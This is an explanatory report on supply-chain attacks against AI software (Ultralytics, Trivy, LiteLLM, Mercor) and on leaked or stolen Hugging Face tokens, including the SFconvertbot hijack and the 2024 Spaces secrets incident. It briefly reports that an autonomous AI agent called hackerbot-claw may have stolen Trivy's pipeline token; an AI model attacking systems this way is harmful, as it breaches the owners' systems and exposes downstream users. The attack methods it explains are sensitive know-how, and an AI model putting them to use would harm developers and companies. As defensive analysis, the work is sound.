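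The person who uploaded the package later claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, according to the security company Wiz (2022). But copying people's SSH keys goes far beyond what a test for dependency confusion requires. Researchers sometimes upload a package to run such a test, and they only need to show that the code ran. Nobody else can confirm that the data was deleted, so the affected users had to replace their keys whatever the uploader's motives.

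### Ultralytics: an infected build pipeline

Ultralytics publishes a popular Python library for YOLO, the family of image-recognition models. In December 2024, an attacker added a cryptocurrency miner to four of its releases. The miner did not appear in the project's source code on GitHub.

The attacker got into Ultralytics through its build pipeline. On GitHub, anyone can propose a change to a public project from a branch, a separate line of work that the proposer names. The pipeline automatically checked the formatting of each proposal. A setting gave this job access to the project's secrets even when a stranger had made the proposal, and the job copied the branch's name into a command without ensuring that the computer would treat it as plain text. The attacker chose a branch name that the computer interpreted as a further command.

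That command fetched a script that altered the pipeline's cache, which holds files from earlier runs so that the pipeline doesn't have to download them again. When the pipeline next built a release, it used the altered files and produced an infected package from clean source code.

According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), the researcher Adnan Khan had reported this flaw on 14 August 2024, and the developers had fixed it the same day. Ten days later, another change to the code brought it back.

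| Infected version | How it reached PyPI | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | the project's own pipeline | 12 hours 24 minutes |
| 8.3.42 | the project's own pipeline | 1 hour |
| 8.3.45 | direct upload with a token | 8 hours 27 minutes |
| 8.3.46 | direct upload with a token | 7 hours 42 minutes |

The last two versions were available at overlapping times, so at least one infected version was available for almost 22 hours in total. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) gives a figure of over 12 hours, which matches the time the first version alone was available.

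A maintainer's account started the release of 8.3.42 about three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed. The new version may have been meant as a clean replacement, but the pipeline infected it too.

Two days later, the attacker published two more releases by a different method. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024), the first two releases had signed records showing that the project's usual pipeline had published them, so investigators knew to look for the fault in the source code or the build. The later two had no such records and no matching activity on GitHub. The attacker had uploaded them with a PyPI token that the pipeline could still read and that nobody had cancelled after the first attack. The token was perhaps left over from before the project began publishing without stored tokens.

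The miner used the victim's processor to earn the cryptocurrency Monero, and the heavy load led to its discovery. Google Colab, a service that runs Python code on Google's machines, blocks accounts that mine cryptocurrency. A user first complained of such a block less than three hours after version 8.3.41 appeared. By the next morning, other users had reported processors running at full load and differences between the package on PyPI and the code on GitHub.

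Some victims had never chosen Ultralytics but used software that depends on it. Complaints also came from users of an add-on for ComfyUI, an image-generation program, and of a tool that translates comics. The reports don't establish how many computers ran the miner. Most of these users probably lost only computing time and, in some cases, temporary access to Colab. A program that copied their passwords would have been harder to notice and could have done them much more harm.

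### Trivy: a security scanner that stole credentials

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner, which checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their build pipelines. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) points out that such tools attract attackers because they need broad access to the systems they check, including settings and credentials.

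In late February 2026, someone exploited Trivy's pipeline, which used the same risky GitHub setting as Ultralytics, and stole a token with wide permissions. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw rather than to TeamPCP, the criminal group behind the later attacks. Snyk, however, describes the agent as one of TeamPCP's tools. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) dates the theft to 27 February and the agent's activity to the following day, and adds that Aqua Security found the agent's behaviour unlike the other events it examined. It remains unclear whether an AI agent started the chain of attacks.

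Aqua Security replaced the stolen credentials on 1 March but didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. At least one still worked while the company was issuing new ones, and the attackers may have used it to read the replacements.

On 19 March, TeamPCP used its remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. It also tampered with trivy-action, a ready-made pipeline step that runs the scanner. Projects usually select a version of such a step by its tag, a GitHub label that points to one commit, but anyone with enough access can move a tag to a different commit. According to GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the group moved 76 of the step's 77 version tags to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a related step. Projects that had deliberately stayed on an older version therefore received the malicious code too.

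The malicious code searched the machine for credentials and then ran the normal scan, so the job appeared to finish as usual. On machines supplied by GitHub, it searched the memory of running programs for short-lived tokens. On a company's own machines, it also searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets, among other things.

The malicious Trivy release was available for about three hours and the altered trivy-action tags for about twelve. On 22 March, the attackers published two more malicious versions as Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Aqua Security took this as confirmation that the attackers had regained access after its first attempt to shut them out. As with Ultralytics, removing the malicious files hadn't ended the attack, because a credential from the first break-in still worked.

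### How the attackers reached LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets programs call many language models, and some companies run it as a gateway, a central server that holds their keys for several AI providers. An attacker who gets into such a server may find all those keys.

LiteLLM's founders trace the compromise to three weaknesses in the project's build pipeline (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026, *Security Townhall Updates*). The pipeline installed the security scanner Trivy without pinning it to a specific version. All the steps shared one environment, so the scan could read secrets that only the publishing step needed. Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI and as Docker images. The founders believe a malicious copy of Trivy ran during a scan and took the credentials.

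Nobody has published direct evidence of that theft. CloudSEK lists missing evidence, including a record of the scan during which the token was stolen and proof that the same token was later presented to PyPI. Snyk dates the theft to 24 March, the day of the malicious LiteLLM releases. It probably happened earlier, unless the pipeline used a stored copy of the malicious Trivy release, which had been gone for more than four days by then.

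Accounts of the next step also differed at first. CloudSEK reported that LiteLLM's compromised pipeline had published the malicious releases. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the attackers probably bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly. The official Python advisory, OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026), likewise describes a token exposed through Trivy, followed by an upload. CloudSEK later told The Hacker News (2026) that the pipeline compromise and the direct upload were stages of one attack, and that its evidence was about the credential theft. LiteLLM's GitHub page had no release matching either package, which also fits a direct upload.

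### Two versions, thirteen minutes apart

The attackers published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, with malicious code hidden in the file that runs LiteLLM as a gateway server. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, the code ran only when a program loaded that part of the library, so a developer who used LiteLLM just to call models from a script would not have triggered it. OSV's advisory, however, warns that loading any part of the package could run the code.

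Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and added a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files from the folder of installed packages when it starts. These files usually list where to find other code, but they can also contain a line of code that Python runs. The malicious code therefore ran every time any Python program started on that installation, even one that didn't use LiteLLM. Python's developers had acknowledged the danger of this feature but hadn't changed it when Snyk published its report.

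A digest check wouldn't have stopped anyone from installing either version for the first time. The attackers had published through a real account, so PyPI listed digests that matched the malicious packages.

The program copied environment variables, SSH keys, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. It also searched for keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and requested credentials from cloud metadata services. It encrypted the results so that only the attackers could read them, then sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, an official-looking address the attackers had registered the day before.

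The program also tried to stay on the machine by installing a background service with the harmless name "System Telemetry Service", which checked the attackers' server every five minutes for something new to run. When Snyk examined it, the server was returning only links to YouTube videos, but the attackers could have replaced these with another program at any time. If the program found a token for Kubernetes, it read all the secrets it could reach there and tried to install itself on every machine that Kubernetes managed.

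### How an engineer found it

The attackers made a mistake in version 1.82.8. The startup file launched a second Python process to do the stealing. That process also read the startup file, so it launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory.

This happened on the laptop of Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch. A plugin in his code editor, Cursor, depended on LiteLLM and fetched the newest version at 10:58, six minutes after the attackers uploaded it. He investigated the frozen laptop with Anthropic's Claude, and FutureSearch (2026) later published the transcript. He opened a public report on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48, and FutureSearch (2026) published a warning the same day.

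The attackers tried to bury his report. Starting at 12:44, they posted 88 comments on it from 73 hijacked accounts in 102 seconds. They then closed it from the hijacked account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive. This achieved little, because people had begun discussing the attack on other sites and soon opened a new report.

Without the mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The miner in Ultralytics was also discovered because it overloaded computers, which triggered Google Colab's automatic abuse detection and then alerted users. Both incidents are therefore poor evidence of how quickly anyone would find malicious code with less obvious effects.

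### Forty minutes or three hours?

The maintainers say that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and most news reports repeat this. Other accounts give up to three hours:

| Account | When PyPI blocked the packages (UTC) | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | not given | about 40 minutes |
| SOCRadar | about 11:19 | about 40 minutes |
| FutureSearch | 11:25 | 46 minutes |
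| PyPI | 13:11, counting from 10:39 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Snyk | about 13:38 | about 3 hours |

PyPI's figure is the most convincing because its own staff blocked the packages. It also fits the timing of the reports. McMahon reported the packages publicly at about 11:48, and PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the shorter figures were right, PyPI would have blocked the packages more than 20 minutes before the first known report.

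The longer period also helps explain the flood of comments. According to PyPI's timeline, the packages were still available at 12:44, so the attackers kept gaining victims while the confusion lasted.

A company that checked its records only for installations between 10:39 and 11:19 could miss most of the period. LiteLLM's advice to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect is safer than relying on its own estimate.

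### Who received the malicious versions

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. FutureSearch counted 46,996, but only for the first 46 minutes, so PyPI's count is the better estimate for the whole attack.

Neither figure is a count of victims, because one company's build pipeline can download the same package many times in an hour, and some downloads go to systems that copy or scan packages without running them. FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as a place where the malicious code ran. That count is probably too high for the same reasons, although on most machines that installed the package, another Python program would soon have started and triggered the code.

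PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time took the newest version. Often the person running the installation could not choose the version because another package was installing LiteLLM as a dependency. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Well-known AI tools, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and DSPy and the experiment tracker MLflow, had to change their requirements that day to exclude those versions.

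LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because its dependency list fixes each package's version, so it didn't fetch the malicious packages from PyPI. People who used LiteLLM's own cloud service or installed the library from its source code on GitHub were also safe. People who built their own Docker images that day, set to install the latest version of LiteLLM, were at risk.

Fixed versions were only part of the reason. Trivy also had access to the credentials for publishing LiteLLM's Docker images, so the attackers could perhaps have replaced the official image, as they had with Trivy's. CloudSEK found no evidence that they tried.

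### Mercor and the AI companies

The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

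The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. Nolan reports that it was unclear how the group had obtained the data. Security researchers believed that TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, which would explain how Lapsus$ got credentials that TeamPCP had stolen. Mercor didn't answer questions about this.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks the claimed total down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. These figures come from court filings and the hackers' claims. Criminals trying to sell data have reason to exaggerate, although the published samples suggest that the hackers had at least some of it. A lawsuit filed on 1 April accuses Mercor of leaving more than 40,000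 people exposed to identity theft.

Mercor's files may also have revealed how the AI companies it worked for choose and label their training data, which they keep secret from one another. By 4 April, Meta had paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI was investigating but had not stopped its projects. Google was reportedly assessing the damage, and Anthropic had made no public comment. These companies could be affected without installing the malicious LiteLLM themselves because Mercor, a supplier they shared, had installed it.

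Attackers reached some victims directly through Trivy. The European Union's cybersecurity team, CERT-EU, concluded with high confidence that attackers used the Trivy compromise to enter a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Checkmarx said that attackers used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its GitHub repositories and publish malicious files.

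Criminals can use stolen credentials long after the theft. SOCRadar found a seller on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of compressed data from TeamPCP's attacks. It also reports that the security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack in which criminals used credentials from TeamPCP. On 2 July, the FBI warned that associates of the group would probably keep using what it had stolen, and told organisations to replace any credentials that the malicious code could have reached.

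### What the August figures measure

In August 2026, CloudSEK published a list of more than 2,500 organisations, based on about 434,000 files that it believes TeamPCP captured. The list includes Nvidia, Cisco, Siemens and Volkswagen. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reported that the attack had affected over 430,000 build pipelines. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) presents the exposure as fact in its headline, but its text says only that it may have happened.

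CloudSEK is partly to blame, because it too has written of 434,000 potentially exposed pipelines. When The Hacker News asked, the company explained that the number was a count of captured files and data transfers. Each file corresponds roughly to one pipeline run, and a single pipeline may run hundreds of times in a few days. The total averages about 170 files per organisation.

CloudSEK calls the figures "reconstructed exposure" and says they don't prove a successful attack on every organisation on its list. It matched files to organisations using clues such as machine names and developers' email domains. A "high confidence" match means the file very likely came from that organisation's systems, not that anyone used a password from it. Volkswagen's entry, for example, has 2,242 pipeline runs and no exposed secrets. CloudSEK would not tell The Hacker News whether any of the organisations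 had disputed their inclusion.

Other companies have been less careful. In *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, Kurmi (2026) calls the same disclosure a victim list and treats every secret as stolen. Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines.

The larger dispute is about how much of this exposure came from LiteLLM. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) appeared in the data before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions came out. The earliest record dates from 18:05 on 19 March, 18 minutes after the attackers published the malicious version of Trivy. SOCRadar concludes that most of the exposure came from Trivy, and SecurityWeek has added this to its report.

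The dates support that conclusion well. Of the 2,188 organisations, 2,085 had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM existed, so only 103 could have been exposed through LiteLLM alone. Some of the 2,085 may also have installed LiteLLM and lost more data on 24 March.

But the figure of 103 is a poor estimate of LiteLLM's victims, because the files come from build pipelines and the LiteLLM attack also reached developers' laptops, such as McMahon's, and servers running the library. With more than 119,000 downloads, it could have affected many organisations that aren't on the list. The August figures are therefore mainly evidence about Trivy, and the number of organisations that lost data through LiteLLM is unknown.

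SOCRadar found that the secrets at risk included OpenAI keys from 157 organisations, Amazon cloud keys from 321 and private keys from 481. It also found tokens for publishing Docker images from 55 organisations, any of which could have become the source of another attack like the one on LiteLLM.

### Further attacks in 2026

TeamPCP used the same method against Telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services. PyPI also attributes this attack to a token exposed through Trivy. According to PyPI's incident report, an automatic quarantine ended the attack 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload. The Python Software Foundation's later account gives a shorter time, under three hours. Even with automatic blocking, the first report of the attack took 1 hour 45 minutes to arrive.

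On 11 May, the security company Aikido discovered a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, in which attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages belonged to the French AI company Mistral AI, according to LiteLLM (2026), whose own packages were not affected this time. SOCRadar attributes the attack on Mistral AI to TeamPCP as well.

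## How do Hugging Face tokens leak, and what can a finder do with them?

The attackers who published the malicious LiteLLM releases needed a stolen credential. A Hugging Face token can give similar power over models and datasets, and an attacker may not have to steal one, because people often publish their tokens by mistake.

### What each kind of token permits

A program can send a Hugging Face token in place of a password. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds:

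| Kind of token | What it lets the holder do |
|---|---|
| Read | download anything its owner can read, including private repositories |
| Write | the same, and change any repository its owner can change |
| Fine-grained | only what the owner selected, for example read one particular model |

A read or write token also carries its owner's rights in every organisation they belong to. Suppose the developer with the customer complaints can edit the company's models and also a popular model published by a research group they help. Anyone who finds a write token from that account can change the models of both organisations, even if the developer created the token only to upload the complaint sorter. A fine-grained token limited to the sorter's repository would put only that repository at risk.

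Fine-grained tokens take more thought to set up because the owner has to choose the permissions. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announced ready-made sets of permissions in July, from "Read-Only" to "Full Access". Organisations still accept the broader read and write tokens by default, and only those on Team and Enterprise plans can refuse them. After the 2024 leak of Spaces secrets, the company planned to retire both broad types, according to TechTarget, but Hugging Face's documentation still lists them as options.

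Some newer tokens are useful to a thief for less time. When a user logs in through the browser, Hugging Face saves a token on their machine that expires unless they keep using it. A build pipeline can also prove its identity at the start of each run and receive a short-lived token, so it has no permanent token that could leak.

### How tokens become public

Many leaks begin when a developer writes a token directly into code. An example script in Hugging Face's own documentation does this, with a placeholder for the real token. A developer who copies the example, fills in a real token and puts the script in a public GitHub repository has published the token. The same can happen with a notebook, a file that holds code together with its results.

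Deleting the line later doesn't solve the problem, because the old commit still contains it. For its *Exposure Report* of November 2025, Wiz searched for leaked secrets at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of private AI firms. It looked through old commits, pipeline logs, short snippets shared on GitHub, forks (copies of a project), including deleted ones, and the personal accounts of people who worked on the companies' code. Of the companies with a presence on GitHub, 65% had leaked secrets that Wiz could verify. One of those had no public repositories. At another, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models.

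Docker images are another common source of leaks. Developers often keep a project's secrets in a file called `.env`. When they copy the whole project folder into an image, this file goes with it, as Morag (2025) explains in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*. Docker builds images in layers. Deleting the file in a later layer hides it from the running program, but anyone who downloads the image can still open the earlier layer. Pagani and Ivanov (2026), in *Containers Don't Keep Secrets*, recovered deleted secrets by scanning each layer separately.

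Developers also copy secrets when they build a new image on top of one that contains them. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a token for the official Hugging Face account of Replicate, a company that hosts AI applications. The token was in the image of one of Replicate's own applications and in the images of 76 others. The paper doesn't report what the token permitted.

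Hugging Face lets Space owners store secrets separately from the code, which avoids most of these mistakes. But a Space can print a secret in its log, and Gu and colleagues found that anyone could read the logs of a public Space. Their tool flagged 936 Spaces that seemed to log secrets. They checked 500 of these by hand and confirmed that 94 did, which suggests about 176 of the 936. Most of the exposed secrets were for other services, such as language models, cloud storage and databases. Some Spaces also logged what visitors typed, including OpenAI keys. By the time the researchers wrote the paper, Hugging Face had fixed several of the problems they reported, but not the public logs.

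### Lasso's search in November 2023

In the best-known study of leaked Hugging Face tokens, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023), researchers at Lasso Security found tokens using the search functions of GitHub and Hugging Face.

User tokens all begin with `hf_`, so they are easy to recognise. A GitHub search for them returned about 2,400 matches but displayed only the first 100, so the researchers ran many narrower searches, each for tokens with a particular pair of letters after the prefix. Hugging Face's search didn't accept patterns and returned some unrelated text, so they had to adjust and repeat their searches there.

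A match could be a made-up example or a token its owner had already cancelled. To check which tokens still worked, the researchers sent each match to Hugging Face's `whoami` service, which reports who owns a valid token, which organisations the owner belongs to and what the token permits. They found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google, VMware and Hugging Face itself.

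Lanyado wrote that "655 users' tokens were found to have write permissions", 77 of them to organisations. The other 578 presumably put only their owners' personal repositories at risk. The number of organisations whose models the researchers could have changed is unknown, because one person can belong to several organisations and several people can belong to the same one. SecurityWeek quotes Lanyado's sentence correctly, but TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* misreports the 655 as organisations' tokens.

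Just 77 tokens gave the researchers write access to the organisations behind three very popular models: Meta's Llama 2, EleutherAI's Pythia, and Bloom, from the BigScience research project. To demonstrate this, they created a model repository called "test" in Meta's Llama organisation. They could also change 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of monthly downloads, and read more than 10,000 private models.

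Lanyado found a separate flaw in an older kind of token that belonged to an organisation instead of a person. Hugging Face had announced the end of these tokens, and its Python library rejected them at login, but the site still accepted them for read access. The researchers made a small change to their own copy of the library and used one of these tokens to download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face then fixed the flaw.

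Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many other owners cancelled their tokens and removed them from public code on the day Lasso told them. Hugging Face said it had cancelled all the tokens Lasso found, but pointed out that users had posted them. Lanyado argued that the company should search for exposed tokens itself and cancel them or warn their owners, as GitHub already did with its own tokens. The mistake is the user's, but the company that issued the token can best limit the damage. According to TechTarget, Hugging Face promised companies finer control over permissions and said it was working with GitHub to keep valid tokens out of public code.

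### Newer counts

Hugging Face has since begun to scan repositories for secrets with a tool called TruffleHog, but Gu and colleagues still found 2,934 different tokens for many services in the source code of 3,209 Spaces.

The largest recent count comes from the security company GitGuardian, which searches new public commits on GitHub. In 2025 it found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services, 81% more than the year before. More than 130,000 of the leaks were Hugging Face keys, a number that had hardly changed in a year. GitGuardian doesn't explain why. Better detection may have helped, or developers may have added other services faster.

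These are the counts that give a figure for Hugging Face tokens:

| Who counted | Where they looked | Hugging Face tokens | Did they confirm that the tokens worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanyado | public code on GitHub and Hugging Face, November 2023 | 1,681 | yes |
| GitGuardian | public GitHub commits during 2025 | more than 130,000 leaks | not stated |
| Gu and colleagues | code and images of 972,546 AI applications, September 2024 to December 2025 | 125 | not stated |
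| Pagani and Ivanov | images from over 90,000 Docker Hub accounts, reported in 2026 | 23 | yes |

Lasso counted 1,681 tokens that worked when it searched, while GitGuardian counted 130,000 leaks over a whole year, probably including many tokens that their owners soon cancelled. The difference therefore doesn't mean that leaks have become 77 times more common.

Checking which secrets work can greatly reduce the count. Pagani and Ivanov began with 98,816 possible secrets of all kinds and confirmed that 199 worked. The true number is higher because they could test only some kinds of credential, but many of the other matches weren't real secrets. More than 50,000 of the matches came from seven files. Of the 199 confirmed secrets, 81 were for OpenAI, Hugging Face or Anthropic.

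*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that GitGuardian's figures depend on what the company's detectors look for and how they treat duplicates. It also gives the company's total for 2024, about 23.8 million secrets of all kinds. GitGuardian's total for 2025 is 28.6 million, which is about 21% higher, but GitGuardian reports a rise of 34%. The company may have revised the earlier total or changed its method.

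GitGuardian also found that commits written with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code contained secrets about twice as often as the average public commit. It suggests that people who produce code faster also repeat unsafe habits faster, such as pasting a key into a settings file to get a demo working, and it doesn't blame the tool itself.

### Removing a token without cancelling it

Many developers delete a leaked secret but leave it valid. Morag examined Docker images uploaded in November 2025 and found 10,456 with exposed secrets, including almost 4,000 keys for AI services. About a quarter of the developers removed the secret within two days, but most of them didn't cancel it. The study's summary says 75% didn't, but it isn't clear which group that figure describes. A thief who copied a secret before its removal could keep using it until it was canceled.

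Researchers who find a token can't always get its owner to act. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to AI companies either didn't arrive or got no answer. Anyone who finds a Hugging Face token can now send it to Hugging Face, which cancels it at once and emails the owner. The site gives the same reply whether or not the token existed, so a thief can't use this service to test stolen tokens.

### What a finder can do, and what others would notice

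A read token is enough to copy private models and datasets. With a write token, the finder can also change what other people download:

| Action | Token needed | What a downloader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Add Python code or a harmful pickle file | write | new files in the commit history, and perhaps a scanner warning or a request to allow remote code |
| Replace the weights | write | a new commit and a different digest, but not what the new weights do |
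| Change a dataset | write | a new commit, and the altered rows if they compare versions |
| Publish a new model under a trusted name | write | very little, because no earlier version exists |
| Copy private models or datasets | read | nothing |

Added code is the easiest change to notice. A user of a standard Llama model would have reason to be suspicious if loading it suddenly required permission to run Python files, but a setup script may already give that permission. The repository's history might not reveal the theft either, because the change would appear under the owner's name.

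Replacing the weights is harder to detect. Anyone can see that the file has changed, but honest developers also update their models, and nobody can judge billions of numbers by reading them. A program can show which numbers changed, but not whether the change is harmful.

A dataset of ordinary text is easier to inspect, at least for someone who compares the original and altered versions. But restoring the old rows doesn't remove what models have already learned from the altered ones. The owners of those models would have to find out which version they used and perhaps train again.

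If someone uses a leaked token to copy a private model, that may be the most serious loss for its owner, because cancelling the token doesn't remove the copy. The copy can also reveal something about confidential data used to train the model. Copying a private model doesn't harm people who download public ones.

### One token that many repositories trusted

Some tokens are dangerous because other people trust the accounts they belong to. Hugging Face ran a Space that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, even someone else's. The Space converted the model, and an official account called SFconvertbot sent the result to the repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject.

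In 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could take control of this service, because the Space opened each file with `torch.load` and no restrictions. Hugging Face had added a confirmation prompt after the Trail of Bits audit, but it protected only people who ran the conversion script from the command line, not the Space.

The researchers submitted a model that ran their own code on the machine. That code could read the bot's token, which was in an environment variable. They also made the machine contact their server, which showed that an attacker could have sent the token out. They didn't take the token.

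The token would have let an attacker propose changes to any repository on the site under the bot's name. Owners still had to accept each change, but they had good reason to trust an official account that offered a safer copy of their weights. The bot had made 42,657 contributions by then, including some that Google and Microsoft had accepted. For one Google image model, downloaded 3.8 million times in the previous month, the bot's proposal was the only one accepted.

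An attacker could have substituted a valid safetensors file with altered weights, because the format doesn't verify that converted weights match the originals. An owner who still has the PyTorch file can check by converting it again on an isolated machine and comparing the result with the suspect file.

HiddenLayer also suspected that an attacker could stay inside the converter and alter every model that later users submitted. Its researchers tested this only in a similar Space of their own, where a function they had replaced was still there after they reloaded the page. In the real service, the same method might also have captured the tokens of users who converted private models. HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the weakness before publishing. It found no sign of tampering in the Google model but couldn't rule out that someone had exploited the weakness earlier.

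### Has anyone altered a popular model with a leaked token?

There appears to be no documented case of an attacker using a leaked Hugging Face token to alter a popular model. Lasso's researchers had the access to do so but created only a test repository. The attackers behind the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer reported did not alter the real model. Criminals may find it easier to open a new account than to obtain a token for a famous one.

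The lack of known cases is fairly good evidence that nobody has left crude malware in a very popular model for long, since scanners examine the files and many people load them. It is much weaker evidence against altered weights, which could go unnoticed for months. Anyone who ran the same searches as Lasso could have found the same tokens, and neither Lasso nor Hugging Face reported checking whether somebody else had used them first.

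## What happened in the 2024 leak of Hugging Face Spaces secrets?

In May 2024, an intruder may have read tokens and keys that their owners had stored as secrets in Spaces, as Hugging Face advised. The owners of the tokens that Lasso found in 2023 had instead put them in public code by mistake.

### How a Space gets its secrets

Suppose the developer with the customer complaints wants colleagues to try the complaint sorter in a web browser. The developer creates a Space and uploads the application's code. Hugging Face builds and runs the application, and rebuilds it after every commit.

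The application needs a token to download the company's private model, but anyone can read the code of a public Space. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* therefore tells owners to enter tokens and keys as "secrets" on the Space's settings page. Harmless settings, such as the model's name, go in public "variables". Once the developer saves a secret, nobody can read its value on the settings page. If someone else duplicates the Space, the copy includes the variables but not the secrets.

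In most Spaces, the running application receives its secrets as environment variables. An owner who supplies a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a Docker image, can also use secrets during the build. Hugging Face's *Docker Spaces* shows how to read one from a file at that stage. In static Spaces, which consist only of web pages, code in the visitor's browser can read both variables and secrets, so a static Space is a poor place for a valuable key.

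Hugging Face has to give the application the exact token, so it must store each secret in a form that it can turn back into the original. It can't scramble secrets irreversibly, as a website can do with passwords that it only has to check. Hiding a secret's value on the settings page doesn't protect it from an intruder who reaches the systems behind that page.

Many secrets are for services outside Hugging Face. A Space's default machine has 16 gigabytes of memory, but a language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 at two bytes per parameter. So it is often easier to send visitors' questions to a model that another company runs, which usually requires a key. In the forum thread *How to manage user secrets and API Keys?*, for example, a user explains how to give an application an OpenAI key through a secret.

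The complaint sorter's Space might hold these three secrets:

| Secret | Why the application needs it | What a thief could do | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face write token | to load the private model and save colleagues' corrections in a dataset | copy or change the owner's repositories | the owner or Hugging Face |
| OpenAI key | to write a short summary of each complaint | use OpenAI's models at the company's expense | the company or OpenAI |
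| Database password | to fetch new complaints | read customers' complaints | the company |

### What Hugging Face disclosed

On Friday 31 May 2024, Hugging Face published its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024). Its staff had detected "unauthorized access to our Spaces platform, specifically related to Spaces secrets" earlier that week. The company suspected, but had not confirmed, that the intruder had read some of the secrets.

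Even so, the announcement's title calls the incident a leak, and some news reports left out the uncertainty. Kovacs's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* first states that the hack exposed secrets and then, a few lines later, that it may have.

Hugging Face cancelled "a number of" its own tokens that were among the secrets and emailed their owners. It brought in outside forensic specialists to investigate the incident and review its security policies. It informed law enforcement and data protection authorities, and advised users to replace any key or token and consider switching to fine-grained tokens.

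These steps could not protect every secret. Hugging Face could have cancelled the write token, but the company in the example would have had to replace its OpenAI key and database password itself. The announcement mentions emails only to people whose Hugging Face tokens had stopped working, so a Space owner whose only secret was an OpenAI key may have learned of the danger only from the announcement or the news. Kovacs reports that Hugging Face notified "impacted users", which suggests a wider warning than the announcement described.

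ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* noted that criminals might have accessed private models, or keys for services such as OpenAI that they could sell, but it reported no case of either.

### Why this was not a repeat of 2023

TechTarget's *Hugging Face tokens exposed, attack scope unknown* called the incident the second exposure of Hugging Face tokens in six months, after Lasso's discovery. That count groups two different problems. In 2023, owners had published their tokens where anyone could find them by searching, whereas the tokens in the 2024 incident were in Hugging Face's own storage, and someone had to get into the platform to read them. Lasso's figures therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the 2024 incident.

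The two problems also need different remedies. A developer can avoid the 2023 mistake by keeping tokens out of code, and Hugging Face warns Space owners when its scanner finds a secret in their code. Owners could not have prevented the 2024 intrusion, but they could limit what a thief gained from it. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each application, so the owner can cancel one without interrupting the others. If each token also has narrow permissions, a thief who gets one from a Space can do little elsewhere.

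### What is still unknown

Hugging Face did not disclose how the intruder got in, how long the access lasted or who was responsible. It also didn't say how many users or Spaces were affected, or whether anyone had used a stolen secret. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that the company didn't immediately answer questions about the number of users and the origin of the intrusion. TechTarget also asked for comment but had not received a reply when it published its article.

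Hugging Face urged all users to act, which TechTarget suggested could mean the leak was substantial. That is weak evidence, since a company that can't tell which secrets an intruder read has good reason to give everyone the same advice.

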